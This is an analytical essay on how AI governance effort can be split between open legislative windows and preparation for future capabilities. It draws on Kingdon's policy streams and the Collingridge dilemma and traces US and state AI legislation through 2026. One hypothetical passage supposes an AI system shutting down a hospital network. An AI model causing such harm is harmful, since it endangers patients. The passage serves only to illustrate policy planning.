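# Dividing AI governance effort between open policy windows and preparation for future capabilities

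## What has to be divided, and why is the choice hard?

AI governance is the shaping of the laws, institutions and norms under which people build and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, defines the field to include both existing and future AI systems, and people who work in it have to think about both. Legislatures are considering rules for today's systems, while the capabilities that cause the most concern may be two years away, or ten, and nobody can give a date. Often the same few people work on current bills and prepare for future capabilities, so a month spent on a bill leaves them less time to prepare.

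The governance effort to be divided consists of the staff time, money, political credit and public credibility that people can use to shape the rules for AI. Money is the easiest of these to replace, since a foundation can renew a grant. But a senator who has taken two meetings about a doomed bill may not agree to a third, and a group that predicted a disaster that never happened has lost credibility that more funding can't restore.

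The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window, a limited period when a proposal is more likely than usual to be adopted. Window work is the drafting, negotiating, lobbying and coalition-building done to get a rule adopted during that period. Preparatory work becomes useful only if a later window opens or a later capability arrives. It includes research, model laws, contingency plans, new institutions and training people.

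### Who spends the effort

Companies spend the most, at least in money that can be counted. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one for every two members of Congress. Companies also spend on elections. Sludge (2026) put the funds of one industry-backed political committee, Leading the Future, at $125 million.

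Government agencies have far less money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests the most advanced models, has about $15 million for 2026, and its British counterpart has almost six times as much, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer is an AI policy publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also employs people who work on public policy.) Lobbyists earned nearly nine times CAISI's 2026 budget from AI work the year before.

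Legislators' staff mostly cover many subjects and are expert in few. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on aides who turn up saying "my boss wants to do something on AI". By then, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Think tanks, advocacy groups and the companies themselves supply the knowledge that staff lack. Funders pay for much of this outside help and may decide how effort is divided more than they realize, because a six-month campaign grant pays for work on open policy windows, while a three-year grant for a research post pays for preparation.

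### What the work looks like

Other people set the timetable for work on open policy windows. When a committee schedules a vote, an aide may have only until that evening to write a memo. Fellows at TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, start by writing memos, reading and drafting letters, and planning a hearing. Window work also includes lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

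Policy work produces text. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by House members Obernolte and Trahan, ran to nearly 270 pages that June and still had blanks for its number and stated purpose. Drafting is getting easier, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House rules let staff use a chatbot to edit or even write legislative materials. But agreeing on the text is as slow as ever, and small things can decide the outcome. When a House committee took up a bill on CAISI, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the office's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it. FedScoop reported Obernolte's explanation that it wasn't possible at that moment to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a procedural rule that held the figure to $20 million.

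Estimating what CAISI would need is preparatory work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the office would need at least $84 million a year for the readiness tasks that the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Such an estimate takes a long time to produce and may go unread until someone needs the figure.

*Advanced AI Governance* sorts the field's research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that makes concrete proposals. The review found more organised literature on the problem than on drafting proposals. This is a little worrying, because legislators who have to act quickly want concrete proposals.

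Preparation can also mean setting up an institution. The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports for Congress between 1972 and its abolition in the 1990s, and at the end it cost $22 million a year, according to Transformer. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a more hurried effort, a new White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI.

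The same activity can count as preparation or as work on an open policy window. A lawyer who drafts a model statute for no particular legislature is preparing. If a committee chair then asks for the draft, the lawyer's further work on it is work on an open window.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and they can seldom do both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it. Later, people can see the harm, but changing the technology is by then expensive and takes a long time.

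*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how cars worked and how people used them, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but change is hard because so many other things have developed around the car and would have to change with it.

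The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, describes a closely related problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge's version is about technology becoming hard to change, and the warning about entrenchment adds that laws can too. This is the standing risk of anticipatory regulation, meaning rules that a government adopts before the technology or the harm exists in practice.

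Governments are also slow. A measure's lead time, from the start of work on it to the day it takes effect, can run to years for a major law. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked a panel of European experts about AI policy in mid-2024. About four in five of the 22 who answered the first round thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, though the panel was small and included only a couple of people from industry. One expert pointed out that the EU's AI Act had taken several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early, so a law can be both late and premature.

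Taken literally, the dilemma would make all of this effort pointless. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that experience refutes this reading. Many new technologies carry familiar risks. A new factory process may emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades, and regulators can act on the pollutant without understanding the process. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are hard to calculate, but competent organisations run these systems and can build in many layers of precaution. The article argues that broad, ill-defined technologies, including AI, are harder to control because a single name covers many different activities and a rule aimed at the name can easily miss the danger. But AI may not belong wholly in that group. A fairly small number of companies train the largest models, so training looks more like nuclear power than the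 everyday use of finished models does.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with this part of the argument. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and much preparatory work is meant to secure it.

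Deciding how much to spend on correctability is harder. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who can't predict anything can't tell whether the likely mistakes are bad enough to justify the expense. Croy's own answer is that the ability to predict is a matter of degree. While little is known, it makes sense to spread resources over varied options, some of them easy to reverse, and to concentrate them as forecasts improve. If that is right, dividing effort between open policy windows and preparation requires at least a rough forecast.

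### Four quantities

Four things need estimating.

For somebody deciding where to spend a month, it is useful to know how much that month would change the chance that the open window yields a law, or change what the law contains. One more advocate working against 307 company lobbyists on a bill's most contested clause may make no difference, but the same person might be able to rewrite a technical definition that nobody else is watching.

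It is also uncertain whether and when later windows will open and later capabilities will arrive. A capability level is what AI systems can do at a given time, described by tasks rather than by date, and a timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a given level. Transformer reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that nothing may happen for a while, and that then capabilities will rise, "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", and interest in strengthening CAISI will suddenly appear. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Such an event may not coincide with the arrival of the capability that matters most. Timelines also affect the leverage of effort, which is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be true. Building an institution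 that takes six years to set up has almost no leverage if the capability arrives in two.

Preparations also differ in their half-life, the time it takes them to lose half their usefulness. A model law with a compute threshold, such as one that applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, may date quickly if developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A trained official probably lasts longer. Ojanen and colleagues' panel leaned the same way when they rated what would keep the AI Act from becoming obsolete. They put funding for enforcement first, ahead of a technology-neutral definition of AI. These ratings are opinions, though they come from people who know the law.

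The last quantity is how much each kind of work helps the other. A failed bill leaves behind text, contacts and a list of everyone's objections, which are all useful preparation. A good costing study done in advance can save an amendment. If every hour of work on an open policy window were also an hour of preparation, there would be no need to divide effort between them. One kind of work can also harm the other, as when a group loses credibility by backing a bad bill and later finds that no one will read its research.

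### Why neither extreme is safe

Suppose a group has ten staff and three years of funding when a legislature takes up a bill that would require companies to test AI models before release. The group assigns all ten people to the bill, which dies in committee. Fourteen months later, an AI system shuts down a hospital network, and the committee chair wants bill text within ten days. The group has only the old bill, which doesn't cover systems already in use, and the committee works from a draft that a trade association has ready.

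Now suppose the ten ignore the bill and write an excellent model law on AI incidents. The bill passes without their input. It gives the work to an agency with no engineers and forbids states from adding their own rules. When the hospital network goes down and the ten offer their model law, the chair turns it down, saying the country already has an AI law.

The example doesn't show what share of effort each kind of work should get, and a single group can reasonably do only one kind if another group is doing the other. But it is a problem when experts have no way to influence the decision. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer, its findings had little influence on what happened. No law requires the government or the companies to listen to CAISI.

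Whether AI needs strict rules is a separate question. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to limit state AI laws. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in a year when the president first relaxed and then lifted a ban on selling its advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, but it was certainly an attempt to use an open policy window to reduce restrictions.

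People who want light rules also have reasons to prepare. They have the most to lose from a law that legislators rush to write out of fear, and having a modest draft ready gives them some protection against that. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress for more money for CAISI and for centres of AI foresight inside the government. It argues that officials could have seen trends such as AI's rising demand for energy years in advance if it had been someone's job to look for them.

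## How do policy windows open and close?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) tries to explain why officials act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. Kingdon studied health and transport policy in the US federal government, mostly through documents and 240 interviews. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) traces his argument to the "garbage can" model, a 1970s account of how organisations make decisions. In that model, people rarely start with a problem and then look for a solution. Some have a favourite solution and want a problem to attach it to, others have a problem and no solution, and the outcome depends a good deal on who happens to meet whom.

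### The three streams

Kingdon applied this picture to national politics and described three separate "streams" of activity, so political scientists call the theory the multiple streams framework.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as problems. A condition can be bad for decades without officials seeing it that way. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes three ways a condition can get their attention. An indicator may get worse, such as a measure of how many people can afford a house. Feedback may show that an existing programme isn't working. Or a focusing event may occur, such as a flood. Even then, somebody usually has to persuade officials that the government ought to deal with the condition.

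The policy stream consists of proposals and the civil servants, academics, consultants and interest groups who work on them. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup. People repeatedly suggest ideas, criticise them, change them and combine them with others. Kingdon called this process "softening up". It also changes the specialists, who may get used to ideas they once thought absurd. Ideas tend to survive if they are technically feasible, affordable and compatible with specialists' values, and if decision-makers are willing to consider them.

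The political stream consists of the government and legislature, interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood. Politicians' perception of that mood is what counts, and it can be wrong. Herweg and colleagues mention a study of German labour market reforms in which key politicians misjudged the mood.

The problem, policy and political streams usually have little to do with each other. A policy window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the political stream. A policy entrepreneur then has a short time to join all three by convincing officials that an existing proposal solves a problem they are worried about and suits them politically. The entrepreneur can be anyone, inside or outside government, who puts time, energy, money or reputation into a proposal. Ken Livingstone, for example, tied his re-election as mayor of London to the success of a congestion charge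 for drivers.

Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, because federal politics is too large for one person to move. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) finds that they can do more in smaller places. The examples include the London congestion charge and a Canadian town's emergency management policy, with $100,000 at stake in the latter. Cairney calls this evidence patchy, but it gives a small group some reason to consider a state or a city before a national legislature.

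Getting officials to take up an issue is different from getting a law passed. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work that splits Kingdon's policy window in two. During an "agenda window", policy entrepreneurs connect a problem to a proposal. During a "decision window", politicians have to find the votes, and party numbers and vetoes become important. In one revision of this model, the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, so most of the bargaining is still to come. Heavy news coverage of an issue can easily lead people to mistake an agenda window for a decision window.

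### How a window closes

Policy windows usually close because officials' attention moves elsewhere. Officials can attend to only a tiny part of what they are responsible for, and something else always comes up. They move on sooner if nobody offers a workable proposal because, as Cairney explains, policymakers don't dwell on problems they can't solve. A window that opened with a change of government can also close with another change, for example when the minister who cared about the issue leaves.

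A window can also close after officials have acted only vaguely. Cairney's example is "prevention" in Britain, the idea that public services should intervene earlier in people's lives instead of reacting to crises. Policymakers supported it enthusiastically, but there was little discussion of what anyone would deliver. On Kingdon's account, the advocates then have to wait for another window, when politicians can reply that they have already dealt with the matter.

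### Why the proposal has to come first

Attention can shift quickly from one issue to another, but a proposal for major change may take years or decades to gain acceptance. This is why Kingdon thought that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore work on a proposal for years and wait for a problem that it could plausibly solve.

This is a strong argument for preparatory work, but that work involves more than writing a good draft. A model law that a think tank hasn't shared isn't ready in Kingdon's sense, because the people who would have to accept it haven't had a chance to object. Getting it ready means circulating it, listening to complaints from agencies and companies, and rewriting it, perhaps several times.

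There are exceptions. Politicians can import a proposal that people in another country have already argued over. Advocates can also try "venue shopping", taking an issue to a different court, agency or level of government where fewer people are committed to the existing policy. And in a severe crisis, the established experts may lose so much authority that nobody needs their consent.

None of these shortcuts is very dependable. Most countries agreed to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but few had the political conditions to adopt them, and some have implemented almost nothing. In Scotland, campaigners won a ban on smoking in public places by recasting the issue as public health, a matter for the Scottish Parliament. Cairney once described the ban as potentially the first of many such shifts, but ten years later had not found another. Importing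 a law also depends on someone having already prepared it elsewhere.

The rule may not hold at all in some political systems. Zhu's study of China, which both of Cairney's articles discuss, found that a proposal could get attention because the bureaucracy had no routine way to carry it out. The rule probably works best in a large legislature where many people can block a bill, such as the US Congress, which Kingdon studied.

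### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Some windows open on a schedule, such as when an expiring law needs renewal, a budget is due, or an election is held. Others open without warning, such as after Kingdon's examples of a plane crash and a "fluky" election result.

In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) tried to find out which kind of window is more common. Howlett counted how often members of Canada's federal parliament mentioned six issues each month between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment. He compared the counts with the political calendar, newspaper coverage, crime rates and unemployment.

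The political calendar had the most consistent effect. Mentions of all six issues correlated with the throne speech, in which the government announces its programme. Five correlated with budgets and four with conferences of the heads of Canada's governments. These correlations were weak, none above 0.28. Members also raised the six issues more often in the months before an election and just after it.

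Howlett also looked for spillover, where a window that opens for one issue lets in a related one. Attention to native affairs and the constitution rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation for acid rain and nuclear power was only 0.10. There was less evidence that politicians simply took up whatever worried the public. Mentions of capital punishment in parliament followed newspaper coverage by about two months, and mentions of drug abuse increased after crime had risen, but the other issues showed little of this pattern. Howlett found no windows that had opened at random.

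That last result is weaker than it sounds. Howlett tested whether each series of mentions looked like random noise, and none did. But one disaster in an otherwise regular series wouldn't make the whole series look random, so the test could easily miss the sort of event Kingdon had in mind. Parliamentary sessions and recesses would also make mentions of almost anything somewhat regular, and a parliament can mention an issue without passing a law on it. Stuart Soroka published a critique of the study in the same journal, and Howlett (1999) replied. Even so, Cairney seems right that it is more sensible to plan for an election than for a random event, since the election's date is usually known.

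Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events don't automatically open policy windows. It depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Advocates can get groups ready in advance. They can also help make the causes and harms clearer, for instance by arranging beforehand for someone competent to investigate accidents.

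### How long attention lasts

Kingdon wrote only that windows don't stay open long, and measured durations are rare. Howlett's study provides something close, the time between peaks in mentions of an issue. It found these intervals with spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. Mentions of Native affairs and nuclear power peaked every four and six months. The constitution peaked about twice a year, drug abuse every six and eight months, and acid rain had both a yearly and a half-yearly cycle. Capital punishment had cycles of five and thirty months.

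These are the times from one peak to the next, so the period of high attention must be shorter. If attention rises and falls smoothly, it is above average for about half of each cycle. That would be two or three months for nuclear power and at most fifteen months for the long cycle in capital punishment. This is a rough conversion of old Canadian data, and Signé reports research suggesting that social media has since made attention cycles faster. Even fifteen months is short compared with the years a major proposal needs, though a few months may be enough to amend an existing bill.

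Some windows stay open much longer. Zahariadis's *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams* compares US national security policy since 2001, where the window in effect never closed, with banking policy after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, where it did close. Zahariadis hypothesizes that the two kinds of window differ less in the size of the changes than in how many policy areas the changes reach.

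If long windows are common, the case for preparing everything in advance is weaker, because advocates can write much of the proposal after the window opens. But nobody can tell at the start how long a window will stay open. A group that waits because it assumes it has years gains little by waiting if it is right, and will have nothing to offer if the window closes in three months.

### How good is the evidence?

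Researchers often cite Kingdon's theory but have seldom tested it. A 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues found 1,933 works since 2000 that cited the theory. Only 311 applied it, and 88 percent of those were qualitative studies. Of the 311, 80 stated a research question and 39, or about one in eight, stated clear hypotheses.

Cairney and Jones looked more closely at 41 studies, most of them from a list that Zahariadis, a leading scholar of the framework, had drawn up to illustrate its use. Three of the studies tested hypotheses. One was Howlett's 1998 study of the Canadian parliament. Another, on violence prevention in Texas schools, found that the same people took part in both the problem and policy streams, so the streams weren't really separate there. Cairney and Jones attributed much of the lack of testing to how easy the theory is to use, since a researcher can read one book,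 or a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study. Testing was much more common, though still poor, in research on a rival theory, the advocacy coalition framework, where a review found that 55 percent of studies did not explicitly test any of the theory's hypotheses.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted another 334 applications of the multiple streams framework between 2014 and 2022. They acknowledge the criticism that many applications lack rigour and point to newer work that uses shared hypotheses.

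Herweg and colleagues try to make the theory testable by specifying what a researcher would have to observe. The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets the criteria for survival. The political stream is ready if an influential politician, such as the responsible minister, actively supports the proposal and is willing to assemble a majority for it. A window opens in the political stream when the government or parliament changes or the national mood shifts. A window opens in the problem stream when an event, an indicator or feedback draws attention to a problem that policymakers consider relevant, most likely because they think it threatens their re-election. For example, Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number but addressed the issue only half a year before the next election was due.

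Both researchers and advocates can use these conditions. Before moving staff onto a bill, a group could ask which politician will secure the votes to pass it. If it can't name one, the window is probably not open yet, even if many articles have been written about the subject.

The main objection to the theory is that people recognise a window only after a policy has passed. A researcher can find some event shortly before any new law and call that the window, but nobody looks for one when nothing passes. Herweg and colleagues quote the complaint that the framework then works as a "deus ex machina". If that is right, no outcome could disprove the theory, and it can't help anyone to plan.

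Some researchers study windows that opened without leading to policy change. One study examines why a national sales tax to fund education failed under President Nixon. Another, by Zahariadis, traces the proposal to sell British Rail through six windows between 1974 and 1992, four in the political stream and two in the problem stream. The railway was not privatised until 1993, so an advocate of the sale who put all their effort into each window would have failed several times.

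This answer works well for windows with a public date, such as a change of government, which anyone can record on the day without knowing what will follow. It is less convincing where the window depends on what politicians were thinking, because researchers often have to rely on memoirs and interviews produced after the outcome is known. Herweg and colleagues also concede that there are few studies of failure, and that most case studies give little detail on how an entrepreneur joins the streams. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, an article on the Obama administration's change of policy towards Myanmar, adds that windows vary in size and suggests that they may be harder to exploit than the well-known successes indicate.

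The theory is a useful list of things to check, but it can't supply a probability. No one has counted how many policy windows open for each law that passes, though that figure would help anyone dividing a budget between open windows and preparation for future capabilities.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Kingdon's framework is awkward to apply to a disaster that has never occurred. The political scientist Rob DeLeo wrote *Anticipatory Policymaking* about this difficulty, and Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster* sets out the argument with comments from DeLeo. In the framework, three things draw officials' attention to a problem: focusing events, feedback and indicators. A focusing event comes too late by definition, and feedback requires an existing policy to evaluate. That leaves indicators, which experts can use to forecast trends.

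DeLeo's example is bird flu. Officials could count cases and deaths, and without those numbers they would have been "operating blindly, more or less". But bird flu was already killing some people. If a harm has never occurred, there are no cases to count, so advocates have to measure something that might come before it, such as what AI systems can do in tests, and persuade officials that the measure is a warning. DeLeo stresses that governments act on indicators only if people accept them as signs of a coming crisis, and opponents will interpret the same numbers differently.

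Officials may also listen to only some of the public's concerns. Signé cites Schiff (2024), which found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics.

Officials have reasons to hold back even when they believe the forecast. In most fields, governments spend far more on relief than on preparedness. An article from UPEN, a network of British universities working on links between research and policy, notes that preventive reform has clear political downsides but benefits that are hard to measure, and that it can seem impossible to achieve within a four- or five-year term. Good preparation can also be hard to recognize. DeLeo points out that no one could tell how good the plans for a bird flu pandemic were, because there was no outbreak to test them.

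Routine windows may therefore be the best opportunity for measures against harms that haven't happened. Budgets come due and laws expire whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an advocate can use those occasions to ask for money for accident investigators. The request will probably be small, since there is no disaster to justify a large one, but the advocate will know the date months or years ahead.

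## What did the AI policy windows of 2022 to 2026 produce?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months politicians who had never given AI much thought were holding hearings about it. In Kingdon's terms a policy window had opened, though an unusual one, because people were reacting to what the technology could do and not to a disaster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a period in which OpenAI openly argued for licensing the most powerful models, the European Union rushed to fit generative AI into its AI Act, and governments gathered for a summit on AI safety.

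In the United States, the main federal result was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week. An executive order needs no votes in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can repeal it just as quickly. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal this one, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025. The institute survived the repeal, but the new administration converted it into CAISI and gave it more of a role in promoting innovation, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

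Congress produced very little. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with people who publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* adds that the annual defence bill included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Neither law set safety rules for the companies building the most advanced models.

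### California's two attempts

State legislatures went further. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest and most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

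Newsom also asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state. Their final report, published in June 2025, focused mainly on transparency. It recommended that companies report incidents and disclose how they manage risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which he rewrote to reflect the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

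SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the audit and shutdown requirements of SB 1047.

New York followed a similar course more quickly. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The policy researcher Anton Leicht calls the final law a weakened version in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315, in early 2026. CSIS sees an emerging consensus in such state bills that developers of the most advanced models should write and publish safety frameworks.

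### The fight over preemption

Opponents of these laws wanted Congress to override, or preempt, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Two weeks later, RealClearPolicy's opinion piece *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) defended the moratorium, arguing that with more than 1,000 state bills pending, startups couldn't navigate the rules and even the largest companies would struggle, so companies would move abroad. The number of bills has grown since then, though most bills in any legislature never become law.

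Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was meant to limit state AI laws. Leicht reports that experts doubted that parts of it were legal, and that even its supporters called it a stopgap until Congress passed a national law.

Both attempts in Congress relied on a must-pass bill whose timetable everyone knew months ahead. This is the kind of scheduled window that looked most dependable in Howlett's Canadian data. But opponents can easily strike one clause from a must-pass bill and keep the rest. Leicht thinks that a single influential legislator can sink such an attempt and that every last-minute push uses up goodwill. Safety advocates who wanted to slip a strict testing rule into a budget would face the same problem.

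### The window of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

By June, Congress had a long draft of the Great American AI Act to discuss, written by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. The clause preempting state laws was a large part of the problem. According to Future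 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which is roughly what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that the preemption clause still made the draft worse than nothing.

On 23 July the two members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary written that week, notes that the bill came only seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

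However, introducing a bill is easier than passing it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Then, in early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products posed existential risks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that over the next week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme. Two House members also started a caucus that planned to work on a federal framework, and another pair promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

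On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window was open "for now". He wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, and Lehane said the company had changed its mind on some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

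A week later, Semafor reported nearly the opposite. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, who was about to seek unanimous consent for a kill-switch bill, told them passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

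Congress was far from setting guardrails for AI, for several reasons. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the danger a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill, but its text had not been released. Several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after Election Day.

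Lehane and Semafor can both be right if they meant different windows. The agenda window was open because officials were paying attention to AI and competing to offer proposals. The decision window was shut because nobody who controlled a vote intended to hold one. An advocate who asked in mid-September which politician would secure a majority could have named a dozen sponsors, but no one in the House leadership willing to schedule the bill. Lehane also used "window" to mean the time left before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. That time may well be short, but an advocate who used it to predict when Congress would vote would have spent September preparing for votes that did not happen.

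### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported on election night that they had 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, with some races still open.

A month later there were three serious bills on the most advanced models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* for Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

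Of the three proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

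None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the FRONTIER Act still included three years of preemption as recently as September. Removing preemption made the bill more acceptable to safety advocates, but it may also have lost the bill its main Republican supporter. Obernolte, who led the original version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

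A problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, California's experts were just publishing their report and Mythos was ten months away. Such a delay is normal for a law that needs a new regulator, trained evaluators and written standards, but a government could shorten it by preparing some of these before the law passes.

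These bills also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. For now they serve mainly as preparation for the next Congress, where passing them will be difficult. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so on the election-night count Democrats would need at least seven Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 14 more senators and 70 more House members than Democrats had that night.

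### Did the early pushes do harm?

Two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had probably asked for too much too soon. Leicht accepted that the risks were real but objected to the drawbacks of pressing for binding rules before the dangerous capabilities existed.

Advocates of strict rules on future systems also lost some credibility. To justify the rules, they had to describe vivid dangers, and their qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Leicht gives the example of AI that helps people design pathogens. Some decision-makers came away thinking this risk was more urgent than the evidence justified, and the advocates lost standing when later studies suggested that current models gave little help. It is also hard to win support for strict rules on future systems, because companies feel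 the burden immediately.

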